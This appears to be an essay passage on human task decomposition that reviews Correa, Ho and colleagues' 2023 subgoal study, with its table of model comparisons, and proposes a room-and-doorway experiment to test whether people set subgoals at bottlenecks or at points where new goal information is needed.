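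In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) used 30 randomly chosen graphs with eight locations each. They propose that people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. A subgoal's value decreases with the number of steps in the resulting route and the time it takes to find that route, both averaged over all tasks. Planning to a halfway point first can greatly reduce the search. With two choices at every step, there are 64 possible sequences of six steps, but only 16 sequences to check if one plans two stretches of three steps separately.

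The analysis included 806 people. Each made 60 trips on one graph, half of them between neighbouring locations. These short trips evened out how often each location was visited, so that people couldn't simply name the place they had seen most often. Participants then answered three kinds of question: which location they would visit on the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

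The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers to the explicit subgoal question than random choice did. Higher numbers are better.

| Account | Improvement over random choice (χ²) |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, searching one step deeper each time | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, searching outwards from the start | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 |
| Tomov and colleagues | 3,679 |
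| Number of earlier visits | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
| Dividing the graph at its weakest links | 1,504 |
| Planning cost, searching at random | 687 |

Betweenness, which measures how many shortest routes pass through a place, also did best on the other two questions. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce planning.

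The comparison did not include new goal information, so its absence from the top of the table is not evidence for or against it. Anyone with the graphs and the answers could add it. But the questions would still favour places to visit over places to decide, because they ask people to name a location on the way.

Participants also moved more slowly from the locations they later named as subgoals. Correa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of planning, but they hadn't registered the analysis in advance or designed the experiment to measure response times. A location on many routes is often also a place where routes to different goals diverge, so the delay could reflect a bottleneck, a need for new goal information, or both.

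### An experiment to separate the two rules

Telling these explanations apart requires a bottleneck where people need no new goal information and an open space where they do. The seven-by-seven room with a north and an east doorway provides the open space. A smaller starting room could open into its south-west corner through a third doorway, the entrance. Participants would see the layout from above, learn their destination at the start of each run, and move one cell at a time by pressing keys.

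In one block of runs, the destination is a tile beyond either the north or the east doorway. In the other block, both possible tiles are beyond the north doorway, one to the left and one to the right of the first cell. Participants have to remember 1 bit in both blocks, so the memory load is the same.

Everyone has to pass through the entrance, but what they do there doesn't depend on their destination. The same is true in the first cell of the large room. In the mixed block, the centre is again the crossing point, where a walker who uses no more information than necessary needs 1 new bit about the destination. In the north-only block, this walker needs nothing new at the centre and 1 bit just beyond the north doorway.

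Betweenness gives the opposite ranking. All routes pass through the entrance, so it scores 1. The centre scores only 0.24, less than some of its neighbours, and its score is the same in both blocks. If people pause where they have to choose what to do next, the predictions are:

| Place and block | New goal information | If transitions are subgoals | If bottlenecks are subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
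| Entrance, both blocks | 0 bits | No extra pause | Pause |
| Centre, mixed block | 1 bit | Pause | No extra pause |
| Centre, north-only block | 0 bits | No extra pause | No extra pause |

Comparing the blocks is useful because the centre looks the same in both. The entrance needs a different control, since a doorway's appearance alone might slow people down. One could draw an identical door frame where people can easily walk around it, and see whether they pause there too.

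Interpreting the pauses requires an assumption about when people plan. Correa and colleagues warn that a subgoal can simplify a plan even if the person makes the whole plan before setting off. The participants' moves provide a second test that doesn't need that assumption. In the mixed block, an economical walker's first six moves reveal nothing about the destination. A walker who chooses at random between equally good moves reveals 0.50 bits on average, and one who chooses a doorway at once and follows the nearest wall towards it reveals the full bit.

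This experiment would separate the transition rule from betweenness more clearly than from Solway and colleagues' account. If most people walked through the centre, Solway's method could also place a subgoal there, because the route to the centre would be a reusable subtask, so a pause there would support both that account and the transition rule. If people's early moves already revealed the destination, crossing points would be much less plausible as human subgoals, though people might still need new goal information just beyond a doorway.
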